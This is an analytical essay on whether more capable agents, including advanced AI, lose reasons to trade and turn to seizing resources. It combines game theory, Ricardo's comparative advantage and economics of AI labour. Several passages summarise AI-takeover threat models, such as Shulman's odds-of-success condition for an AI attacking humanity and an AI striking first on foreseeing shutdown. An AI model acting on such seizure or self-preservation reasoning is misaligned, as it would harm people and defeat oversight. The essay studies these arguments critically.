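# Does greater ability undermine specialisation, trade and cooperation among agents?

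## The argument from self-sufficiency to seizure

An agent specialises when it does only some of the kinds of work its needs require and relies on others for the rest. A baker who makes only bread has to get shoes, medicine and roof repairs from other people, some of whom want the baker to stay in business. A self-sufficient agent produces everything it uses and exchanges nothing, a condition economists call autarky. Most people, firms and states are somewhere between the two.

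Enhancement, meaning any rise in an agent's ability to learn, reason or carry out tasks, might seem to push an agent towards self-sufficiency. The agent could be a person, a state, a firm or an AI system. One line of reasoning goes further and ends in violence. An agent that bakes better bread than the baker has no use for the baker, but it may still have a use for the oven. The last step in that reasoning is seizure: taking what others hold without their consent. The literature also calls it appropriation or predation. In numbered form the argument runs:

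1. An agent that can do every task has no reason to specialise.
2. Without specialisation there is nothing to gain from trade.
3. Without gains from trade, other agents matter only for the resources they hold.
4. Taking those resources costs less than buying them.

So seizure is the agent's dominant strategy, the choice that is best for it whatever the others do.

This numbered version is a reconstruction, because the argument seems to have no standard text and writers who come near it usually state only one or two of the steps. Grace (2023), who rejects the argument, comes closest to setting out all of it in print. *We don't trade with ants* responds to people who dismiss the hope that advanced AI would trade with humanity by remarking that humans do not trade with ants. Grace spelled out the reasoning behind that remark: ants have nothing people want, people do everything better anyway,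 and people could simply take whatever ants did have ("Why negotiate when you can steal?"). The argument concerns the loss of a reason to exchange, which distinguishes it from the worry of the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, summarised in *Moral Enhancement*, that technology is giving more and more individuals the power to destroy humanity.

### Who holds the premises, and what bears on them

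Hardly anyone defends the claim that an all-capable agent would not specialise. People assume it without argument when they picture an agent that does everything better. But an agent that can do every task may not have time to do them all, and learning a task, setting up for it and switching to it from another all take time or other resources. The relevant models are those in which agents spend resources to acquire each skill and decide how many to acquire. Observation can also show whether more capable people, firms and machines divide their work less.

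The second premise is too strong. Two agents who each make everything they can may still own different things, one a mine and the other a well, and gain by swapping. People also reach the premise by wrongly inferring that an agent that is better at everything has nothing to gain from trade. This confuses absolute advantage, which is making a good with fewer resources than another agent needs, with comparative advantage, which is making it at a lower opportunity cost (giving up less of other things to make it). Arithmetic alone shows that an agent can be worse at every task and still have a comparative advantage in one of them.

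Some of the most forceful defenders of the conclusion need neither of these premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), who has long warned that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, accepts the law of comparative advantage but denies that it protects anyone. Yudkowsky points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. The textbook calculation also assumes that every worker survives, but a worker whose output is worth less than its upkeep may not. In this version of the argument, the gains from trade can be real as long as they are smaller than the gains from taking.

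Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the same comparison in mathematical terms in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which is the most careful published support for the idea that others matter only for what they hold. They divide a universe into regions. An agent's actions in each region may use up resources or yield new ones, which it can then use in other regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility. If it can collect resources from such a region without permanently giving any up, and can use them to reach a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan includes collecting them. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's condition could matter to it. In a toy example, the regions consist of bits, and the agent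 burns bits for energy to set other bits to 1. If enough bits elsewhere still need setting, it burns all of the bits, or all but one, in the region it does not care about.

The theorem is sound, but it includes no second player who could refuse, hide anything or fight back. Resistance enters only if the modeller builds it into the costs of acting in the stripped region. The theorem therefore shows that resources are worth having, but leaves open how an agent would best get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say that their agent trades as long as trade yields more than force. They were responding to Hall and Waser, who had expected powerful AI to behave well for the sake of trade and cooperation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that trade may well be the easier route for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have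 universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro also leaves the route open, predicting that systems will go after others' resources "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

Whether others matter *only* for their holdings depends on what else they could supply. A million of Grace's ants could live on about two kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that five dollars' worth of sugar would hire them to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Nobody could get that service by force, since killing the ants yields only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace says people don't buy it because they cannot communicate with ants. Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of removing it.

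*AGI and war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same fact about labour but reaches the opposite forecast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy.) Today most of the value of production goes to people, and people are hard to control, so conquering Mexico would destroy much of what makes it valuable. Once AGI does the work, wages fall to the cost of running the machines, and the valuable things left are land, minerals and equipment, which are easy to steal. Force is a poor way to obtain labour in both Grace's account and the post's. The two accounts differ on how much of the world's wealth will still take the form of labour, an empirical question whose answer depends on the date.

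The remaining claim is that taking costs less than buying. Thompson (2025) assumes this in the payoffs of *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, reasoning that a thief avoids the market price. But a thief also has to arm, which means spending resources on the ability to seize or defend that could have gone to production. Fighting destroys some of the prize, and the attempt may fail. The value of an advantage in arms depends on decisiveness (*m*), which measures how strongly a lead in arming increases a party's share of whatever is being fought over.

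Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, put the risk of failure at the centre. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity has less motive to try, because it has to weigh cooperation against both a successful attack and a failed one. In symbols, let *C* be the value of cooperating, *S* the value of a successful attack, *F* the value of a failed one and *p* the chance of success. Attack pays only if

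*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

With *S* = 5, *C* = 3 and *F* = 0, the attacker needs a better than 60 per cent chance of success. If the value of cooperation rises to 4, it needs a better than 80 per cent chance. Models of conflict, the history of raiding and war, and laboratory games in which people may produce or steal all bear on these quantities. The number of tasks the attacker can do for itself does not determine any of these quantities.

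### Five meanings of enhancement

"Enhancement" can mean producing more at every task, learning new tasks more easily, fighting better, having better foresight, or being able to copy oneself. An agent could have any one of these abilities without the others, and they are relevant to different parts of the argument.

An agent that outproduces others at every task has an absolute advantage in all of them, but a uniform improvement in its abilities doesn't change its opportunity costs. Someone who becomes ten times faster at both farming and surgery still gives up the same number of operations for each tonne of wheat. Easier learning threatens specialisation more directly, because much of the reason for sticking to one trade is the time and effort needed to learn a second. *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (McIntosh, 2010) lists, among the more speculative prospects, knowledge that a mind could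 download and absorb at once. An agent with that ability might need its neighbours less even if it were no better than them at any single task.

Greater fighting ability makes it easier to take things by force, but it does not directly change the value of trade. Discussions of very powerful AI often confuse the two. In a law review article on whether legal rights for AI systems would make humans safer, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe "high-power" systems as ones that could reliably overpower humanity. They add that such systems may neither need anything from humans nor face any risk in attacking them. Needing nothing from others is separate from being able to attack them safely. A hermit can be self-sufficient without threatening anyone, and a strong raider may depend entirely on grain stolen from farmers.

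Salib and Goldstein treat strategic reasoning, the ability to predict other agents' decisions and plan around them, as separate from power. An AI that foresees its owners switching it off may strike first, but the same ability lets it foresee retaliation and the loss of future business. How much these later losses matter to the agent depends on its patience, or discount factor (*δ*), the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. An agent may predict them accurately and still care very little about them.

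An AI that can copy itself can work with its copies instead of with outsiders. Salib and Goldstein note that even an AI less intelligent than a human can clone itself instantly, and that coordinated copies with identical goals would behave as a single decision-maker. In *AGI and war*, the victor fills the conquered country with copies of its own AGIs and so loses little in trade. Copies also make an AI less limited by the hours in a day than a single worker is. If the copies divide tasks among themselves, however, they still specialise, but within a group that excludes outsiders.

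The effect also depends on whether one agent improves or all of them do. McIntosh treats enhancement as a security dilemma, in which one party arms for its own protection, others see a threat and arm in response, and nobody ends up safer. States, firms and individuals adopt the technology partly because they fear falling behind. Early adopters gain an advantage but pay more for the technology, and later adopters can erode that advantage. If everyone's fighting ability doubles, no one necessarily has a better chance of winning than before, though the fights may do more damage. Most of the alarming scenarios depend on a gap in ability. McIntosh cites the warning of George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi that a new "posthuman" species would regard ordinary people as "fit for slavery or slaughter", which presupposes that some people remain unenhanced. Easier learning, by contrast, could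 weaken the case for exchange even if every agent benefited equally.

### Trade or take

The argument's conclusion is a claim about dominance, which is stronger than it may look. Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose once whether to trade or to take, without knowing the other's choice. Taking includes arming to do so, and an agent that trades leaves itself open to attack. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

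| | B trades | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A takes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B trades, A gets 5 by taking and 3 by trading. If B takes, A gets 1 by taking and 0 by trading. Taking is better for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy, and by symmetry it is B's as well. Both therefore take and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both traded. This outcome is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma.

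The payoffs, in thousands, come from Salib and Goldstein's game, in which humans and AIs either "attack" or "ignore" each other. Only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein derive it from four assumptions: a successful attack is valuable, attacks destroy some resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many situations and is the hardest to escape.

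Taking is better than trading against a defenceless agent, since 5 beats 3 in the left-hand column, but it is dominant only if it is also better in the right-hand column, where the other agent takes. If a fight between two takers leaves each with −1 instead of 1, taking is still better against an agent that leaves itself open, but against an agent that takes, A does better to give way and get 0. Taking is then no longer dominant. This is the game of chicken, which has two equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice. In one, A takes and B yields, and in the other, B takes and A yields.

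If we restore the 1 and raise the value of mutual trade to 6 for each agent, taking from an agent that leaves itself open is no longer worthwhile, since it yields only 5. Mutual trade becomes an equilibrium, but mutual taking remains one, so each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

The first three premises concern the size of the top-left payoff. If self-sufficiency eliminates the gains from trade, the 6 may shrink to the 3 that each agent produces alone, and taking from the defenceless becomes attractive. The premises don't affect the right-hand column, where the losses from fighting an armed opponent determine the best choice. If B can never resist, that column disappears, and the best strategy against the defenceless is also dominant. But that result depends on B's weakness, which doesn't follow from self-sufficiency,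 since an agent can be entirely self-sufficient among neighbours who are well able to defend themselves.

The table also leaves out a third choice, to do neither. An agent with no use for trade can keep to itself, and Thompson remarks that a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal. *The Intelligence Curse* describes a related outcome inside states and firms, where the powerful may stop investing in people once AI removes the need for them.

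## Why an agent that is better at everything can still gain from trade

An agent that does not trade has to make everything it uses. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that this can be wasteful even for an agent that outperforms its neighbours at every task. In his example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs only 90 and 80. If each country makes one unit of each, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes both units of cloth, Portugal makes both units of wine and they swap one for one, England works 200 hours and Portugal 160. Each country still ends up with one unit of each good, and Portugal saves 10 hours even though it makes cloth faster than England does.

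### Two hamburgers for a cat video

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies Ricardo's reasoning to a far wider gap in ability. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is 2,000 times as efficient at hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at videos.

To make one video, the person gives up one hamburger and the AI gives up four. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in videos and the AI in hamburgers. Suppose the person trades the AI one video for two hamburgers.

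| | Cost of making it alone | Cost through trade | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person obtains two hamburgers** | 20,000 joules | 10,000 joules (one video) | 10,000 joules |
| **AI obtains one video** | 20 joules | 10 joules (two hamburgers) | 10 joules |

Any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off. The person would do better to cook if a video brought in less than one hamburger, and the AI would do better to make its own videos if it had to give more than four.

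One person could not supply all the videos that an enormous AI economy might want, so the AIs would keep making both goods. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory. As Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed*, when there are two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. A much larger country makes both goods, and its own production costs set their relative price. Here that price would be four hamburgers per video. The person would get the entire gain, because the AI would trade hamburgers that took 20 joules to make for a video it could have made with 20 joules. So where competition sets the price, the stronger side may gain almost nothing from a trade that greatly benefits the weaker side.

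### The same energy in the AI's hands

In the same example, the AI would gain 1,000 times as much by taking the person's energy as by trading. Trading saves it 10 joules. The person spends 10,000 joules on one video, and the AI could make 500 videos with that energy.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that the AI would try to seize the person's energy even with very little chance of success. By the paper's estimate, if the person could make 100 videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would try even with a one in 50,000 chance. This figure leaves out the trade that a failed attempt would destroy. The AI could make 50,000 videos with the person's daily million joules, so a one in 50,000 chance of getting them is worth one video on average. But 100 peaceful swaps would save the AI 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 videos. If the AI lost only those savings by failing,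 it would need a better than one in 1,000 chance of success, and a higher chance still if failure also brought retaliation. Even a threshold of one in 1,000 offers the person little protection.

The example also leaves out a better trade. If the AI can seize and use the person's energy, it can also buy it. Suppose the person stops making videos and sells the AI 10,000 joules for 1,000 hamburgers. Making the hamburgers takes the AI 5,000 joules, so it gains 5,000, and the person has 1,000 hamburgers instead of one. Seizure would then gain the AI only twice as much as trade, so it would need better than even odds of success to be worth attempting. If the person accepted two hamburgers instead, the AI would keep 9,990 joules and have almost no reason to risk a fight, while the person would eat as well as under the original swap. (If the joules are muscular effort, the person cannot sell them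 separately from the work, but then the AI cannot seize them either, except through forced labour.) Trading resources may therefore bring large gains even when trading labour brings tiny ones.

### What the theorem assumes

Ricardo's result depends on four conditions:

1. The two sides have different opportunity costs.
2. The more capable side can make only a limited amount.
3. Arranging the trade costs less than the trade saves.
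4. Each side owns its resources securely enough to refuse a bad deal.

Making the AI better at everything by the same factor does not affect the first condition. If it becomes twice as efficient, a hamburger takes it 2.5 joules and a video 10, so it still gives up four hamburgers per video. The original swap still saves it half a video's worth of energy. But with the person's 10,000 joules, the AI could now make 1,000 videos instead of 500. The gains from trade, measured in goods, stay the same, while the gains from seizure grow.

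Uneven enhancement can increase the gains from trade. If the AI improves tenfold at hamburgers alone, it gives up 40 hamburgers for each video it makes, so it can offer the person many more hamburgers per video. The gains disappear if it instead improves at videos until each takes 5 joules, the same as a hamburger, because both sides then give up one hamburger per video. Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025) describes this case as perfect substitution, which requires an AI to replace the same number of people in every task. An AI worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute. Tabarrok considers perfect substitution unlikely, since even people with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. Agents with identical opportunity costs may still have other reasons to specialise, such as the effort of learning a second trade.

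General enhancement can still end trade through the third condition. Suppose that finding the person, explaining the job and checking the result takes the AI 8 joules. The original swap saves it 10 joules, so it trades. After its efficiency doubles, the same swap saves it only 5. Even if the person accepted little more than one hamburger per video, the AI would save less than 7.5. If dealing with people still takes 8 joules, because people talk no faster than before, the AI stops trading even though its comparative advantage hasn't changed.

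In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, the blogger Steve Newman expects that for many jobs, an AI will finish the work in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. Newman adds that poor work can waste valuable inputs. A low wage makes up for slow work more easily than for that kind of loss. Few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, or a human delivery driver if AIs drove much more safely.

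*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and forces everyone there to work. The dictator still has reason to assign each country the work where it has a comparative advantage, because that produces the most wine and cloth. But nothing in this reasoning gives the Portuguese a share. In Ricardo's model, a country that dislikes the terms can go back to making its own goods, whereas the conquered Portuguese must obey or die. The theorem compares trade with being left alone, so it doesn't show that a stronger party will leave a weaker one alone.

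### Copying and capacity

The limit on capacity is the most disputed point. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He imagines Marc, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway. There is only one Marc, so any hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals.

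Unlike Marc, an AI can be copied. One commenter on Tabarrok's post estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to raise, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes to start. If copies were free, one copy could make the deals while another typed. But copying software does not create the chips to run it, and Smith bases the argument on this shortage. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same argument, since AI has limited computing power (compute) just as people have limited time.

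In Smith's main example, an AI using one gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If only one gigaflop is available, the total is highest, at $2,200, when the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. The AI is five times as good a doctor as the human, but using it as one would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

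A second gigaflop would let the AI do both jobs, unless someone had a better use for it. Smith replies that someone always will. As AI makes society richer, people find more things to want from it, so the value of its best uses rises and its opportunity cost never falls to zero. He is right, but that opportunity cost may still be very low. If suppliers can build another gigaflop for $50, competition will push its price towards $50. If five human appointments do as much good as one by the AI, an hour of human doctoring then saves a fifth of a gigaflop, worth $10.

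Compute is scarce for now. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to an overview listed in *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. In an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped in AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. The frontier-model figures are small beside a world workforce of more than three billion people, though a copy can work day and night. But the limit is easing quickly. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

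In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, Newman asked Smith why anyone concerned only with output would feed and house people instead of spending the same resources on chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials that maintain houses could go into robots. Smith answered that the argument needs some obstacle to turning energy into compute, and suggested that the rising cost of chip factories might be one. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman objected that the world could still build more factories, including older designs, and Smith agreed.

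Smith and Newman ended closer together than their essays suggest. Both accepted that people would have plenty of work if the number of AIs were limited, either naturally or by governments restricting the energy that data centres use. Sharing out wealth could make the question of jobs less urgent. They agreed that without any of these, and with AI replacing human skills across the board, some part of the population, possibly a large one, would become poor. Newman doubted that a serious natural limit would appear. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he presented it in a new introduction as a case for some limit on data centres.

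They disagree about which resource runs out. If chip factories are the limit, keeping a person alive takes nothing from the AIs, because people use no chips, and any useful work the person does is a gain. If energy or land is the limit, people and AIs compete for it. Another commenter on Tabarrok's post asks what happens when a 10-watt AI outperforms the best people at everything. A human body needs about 100 watts, so the energy that keeps one person alive could run ten such AIs. The person's best job would still be the one where they have a comparative advantage, but using the energy to run ten AIs may be worth more.

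### Ants and horses

Grace blames the lack of trade with ants on humans' inability to communicate with them, which is an extreme case of the third condition. Grace suspects the problem goes beyond language, since an ant may lack the concepts to understand an offer or the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes earlier. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, and they could make a deal without sharing most of their concepts.

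This shows that a great difference in power isn't enough to eliminate the gains from trade, but not that people will always have something to sell. Grace concedes that ants can do many things that people cannot, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She wonders whether AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with humans. Restrepo's model deals with that later stage, when people have no unique skill left. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, suggest reading it as a formal version of the case for trading with ants.

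Horses are a harder case, because people did employ them and could direct their work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* traces how long demand for horses lasted as technology improved. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport increased the quantity of goods so much that demand for horses held up. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine replaced horses more generally, as tractors and motor vehicles gradually improved until they could do nearly all of a horse's jobs. This took decades. Most American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor in 1940, but by 1960 the number of horses in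 the United States was 85 per cent below its peak.

Horses kept a comparative advantage even as tractors replaced them. In the essay's worked example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough who gives one to the horse frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If haulage earns 5 cents per ton-mile, the horse brings in 50 cents a day. If feeding and stabling it costs 60 cents a day, the farmer does better without it. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this did not save the horses, because they also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

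*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* rejects the comparison with horses because horses never traded. They did not own themselves and could not opt out, so Ricardo's theorem never applied to them. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it does little to help a worker whose labour is worth less than food and rent.

Tabarrok gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. Engines outperformed horses by roughly the same factor at every task, whereas AI's advantage over people varies from task to task. People can use new technology to become more productive, but a horse cannot drive a tractor. And people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the new wealth on things that other people make. The first reason is weaker than it looks because, as Tabarrok acknowledges, specialisation could increase the quantity people produce while the price of their output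 falls even faster. A buyer who can get both ploughing and haulage more cheaply from a tractor has no reason to keep a horse, even if the tractor's advantage differs between the two. The second reason depends on machines continuing to need human operators. The third is a real difference between people and horses, but it concerns who owns the AIs, not the value of human work.

### No floor under wages

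The theorem shows that a person who can refuse a trade does not lose by making it. It does not determine how much the person earns, and *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that it does not determine the number of jobs or the distribution of the gains either. Wages under advanced AI therefore depend on other features of the economy, above all on how much work only people can do.

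While plenty of work remains that AI does not do, progress in AI can raise the wages of the people who do it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030. Firms in the model assign tasks by comparative advantage, giving a task to capital, which includes AI, if its productivity relative to a worker's exceeds its cost relative to the wage. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. In all other occupations it is 34 per cent higher, because what those workers produce has become relatively scarce. Labour's share of income still falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios and leaves out rapid progress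 in robotics, which could expose the other occupations to automation too. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek expects wages to rise until automation passes a threshold and then collapse.

Restrepo analyses an economy in which AI can do every task, given enough compute. He calls tasks that growth requires, such as producing energy or food, "bottlenecks". The efficient course is to use AI on every bottleneck, alongside any people who still do that work. A simple reading of Ricardo might suggest that AIs take half of the bottlenecks and people the other half. But AI output would then grow with the supply of chips while human output stayed the same, and the human half would limit the growth of the whole economy. People may keep some inessential work to themselves.

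Once that happens, a person's work on these tasks is worth the compute it saves. If a worker's task would take α units of compute, and each unit can produce *A* units of output elsewhere, the wage is *A* × α. For inessential work that only people do, the wage is below this level, since otherwise AI would take the work over. So wages in Restrepo's model have a ceiling, which improvements in AI can lower. The cost of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen thirteenfold in a year. If an AI can do an hour's work for $100 and that cost falls at the same rate, the ceiling drops to less than $8 after a year.

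Total income keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of it approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, ten billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that wages as a whole would be no lower than before AI. A representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy their combined wages outside it must be at least as high, though some individuals could still lose out. The argument fails if production also needs land or energy in fixed supply, because workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand those supplies, and that even if it did not, the sum of wages and the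 returns to land would rise. That increase would help workers only if they owned some of the land.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats fixed resources as the central problem. (AGI here means AI that can replace people in all work.) Barnett starts from a standard production function,

*Y* = *T* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *N*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *Y* is output, *T* technology, *L* labour including AI, *K* capital and *N* land. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *g* while land and technology stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of *g*⁻ᶜ. Take exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 purely for illustration. A thousandfold increase in labour and capital then cuts the wage by half, and a doubling of *T* would restore it. If labour alone grew a thousandfold, the wage would fall by about 94 per cent.

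Barnett expects technological progress to offset this pressure for years, perhaps until well after AGI arrives. But physical limits must eventually slow progress, while land remains scarce. In a purely human economy, when wages fall below subsistence, starvation shrinks the workforce and wages recover. But AIs that need less energy than humans do can keep working at wages too low for any human to live on. Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

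The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that whether wages rise or fall depends on how closely machines substitute for workers and on how much output changes when labour and capital both double. He assumes that AI and robots can produce everything and become abundant, and that technology does not otherwise favour one kind of machine over another.

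| If labour and capital double, output | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| **less than doubles** | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| **doubles** | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| **more than doubles** | Wages rise | Wages rise |

A fixed supply of land puts the economy in the top row, where Barnett expects it to end up. Trammell thinks the middle row is a reasonable approximation for now, because natural resources account for only a small share of income today. In the comments, Barnett agreed with the conditions and found those that lower wages fairly plausible.

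Trammell adds that owners can move capital from tools that help workers to machines that work alone. If those machines improve much faster than the tools, owners will provide workers with fewer and fewer tools, and wages can fall towards zero even where the table predicts a rise.

Low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments. The person who sells 10,000 joules for 1,000 hamburgers also lives on property rather than work. Such an income lasts only as long as stronger agents pay for what they could take instead.

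## Why equally able agents may still specialise

Ricardo's theorem needs a difference in opportunity costs, so it gives two identical agents no reason to trade. Adam Smith described another reason in 1776. Yang and Ng (1998), in *Specialization and Division of Labor*, credit him with the idea that specialising causes differences in productivity, rather than resulting from them. If two equally gifted people take up baking and shoemaking, ten years later each will be far better than the other at their own job. Economists call this endogenous comparative advantage because the agents' own choices create it. An enhancement that made every agent equally gifted would remove inborn comparative advantage, but would not by itself remove this kind.

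The advantage of specialising comes from increasing returns, meaning that an agent that doubles the time it spends on a task more than doubles its output. One reason is that practice improves skill. A worker who stays at one job also loses no time switching and is well placed to invent a machine for it. Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that specialising saves on training, because fewer people have to learn each trade. John Rae thought in 1834 that the larger saving came from tools, because a jack-of-all-trades leaves most of their tools idle at any moment.

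### What a second skill costs

Suppose two identical agents each have 100 hours and want bread and shoes in equal amounts. Learning either skill takes 20 hours. An agent that learns both has 60 hours left, or 30 for each good. If one agent learns only baking and the other only shoemaking, each can work for 80 hours. They swap half of what they make, so each ends up with 40 hours' worth of bread and 40 of shoes, a third more of each good than if it had learned both skills.

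| Hours to learn each skill | Productive hours of a generalist | Productive hours of a specialist | Gain from specialising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 98 | 99 | 1% |

Exchange also takes time, since the agents have to find each other, agree on terms and check the goods. They gain from specialising only if trading takes each of them less time than learning the second skill would. If a skill takes 20 hours to learn, each agent could spend 15 hours trading and still save five, but if it takes one hour, an hour of trading leaves no gain.

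In this example, the gain is still a third if both agents produce twice as much per hour. If they have 200 hours instead of 100, it falls to 12.5 per cent, so doubling their working lives has the same effect as halving the time it takes to learn. Faster learning reduces the gain directly, because the gain comes from the learning time that specialisation saves.

The number of skills matters too. If an agent has *T* hours and needs *s* skills that take *L* hours each, specialising in one of them raises its productive time by a fraction

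(*s* − 1)*L* / (*T* − *sL*).

If each agent has 100 hours and each skill takes one hour to learn, the gain from specialising is 1 per cent with two skills, 10 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with fifty. A steady supply of new kinds of work can therefore offset some of the effect of faster learning, provided that trading with many partners doesn't use up the time saved.

Academic careers fit this pattern. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, observe that more people take advanced degrees in both law and economics than in both medicine and economics, and they explain the difference by the much greater investment that a medical degree requires. One person does the work of two specialists when the second training takes fairly little investment, but when it takes a lot, the specialists stay separate and cooperate.

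In the bread and shoes example an agent either has a skill or lacks it. Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, let agents choose how far to develop each one. As Yang and Ng set out the model, an agent maximises

*V* = *w*₁*k*₁*t* + *w*₂*k*₂(1 − *t*) − *C*(*k*₁, *k*₂),

where *t* is the share of working time it gives to the first activity, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are its skill levels, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the rewards for each, and *C* is the cost of learning. A skill costs the same to acquire however many hours the agent later uses it, so the agent does best to acquire one and use it all the time. It remains a generalist only if learning one skill makes the other so much cheaper that the overlap outweighs this advantage.

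For example, let both rewards be 1 and let each skill cost half the square of its level. An agent that divides its time equally does best by raising both skills to 0.5, which nets 0.25. A specialist does best by raising one skill to 1, which nets 0.5. If the cost of learning falls to a tenth, both agents learn ten times as much. The generalist then nets 2.5 and the specialist 5, so specialising still doubles the return.

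In Rosen's model there is always more to learn, which is why this result differs from the table, where easier learning made specialising almost pointless. Suppose instead that nobody can get better than level 1. After learning becomes ten times easier, the generalist masters both skills and nets 0.9, while the specialist nets 0.95, only about 6 per cent more. So easier learning removes most of the reason to specialise in work that an agent can master completely, such as typing or tying knots. In surgery or mathematics, where the best practitioners are still improving, a faster learner may go further into one field.

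### How large a team should be

Specialists have to fit their work together. Becker and Murphy modelled the balance between the benefit of narrower jobs and the cost of combining them. All their workers start out identical, and a product requires a continuous range of tasks, every one of which somebody must do. A team of *n* workers divides the range into *n* equal parts. Because each member covers only 1/*n* of the tasks, each task gets *n* times as much of a worker's time as it would from someone working alone. The worker spends part of that time learning the task and part doing it. Output per member, before any costs of coordination, is

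*B* = *AH*ᵍ*n*ᵃ.

*A* stands for technology, *H* stands for general knowledge, and *g* measures how much general knowledge helps. The exponent *a* measures how much a worker gains by spending more time learning a single task. If *a* is zero, a larger team produces no more per member than a lone worker.

Each member also bears a share of the cost of coordination, λ*n*ᵇ, which grows with the team. Members of a large team keep a smaller share of what they produce, so they have more reason to shirk. Any one of them can hold up the rest by demanding better terms, and messages are more likely to go astray. Net output per member is therefore

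*y* = *AH*ᵍ*n*ᵃ − λ*n*ᵇ.

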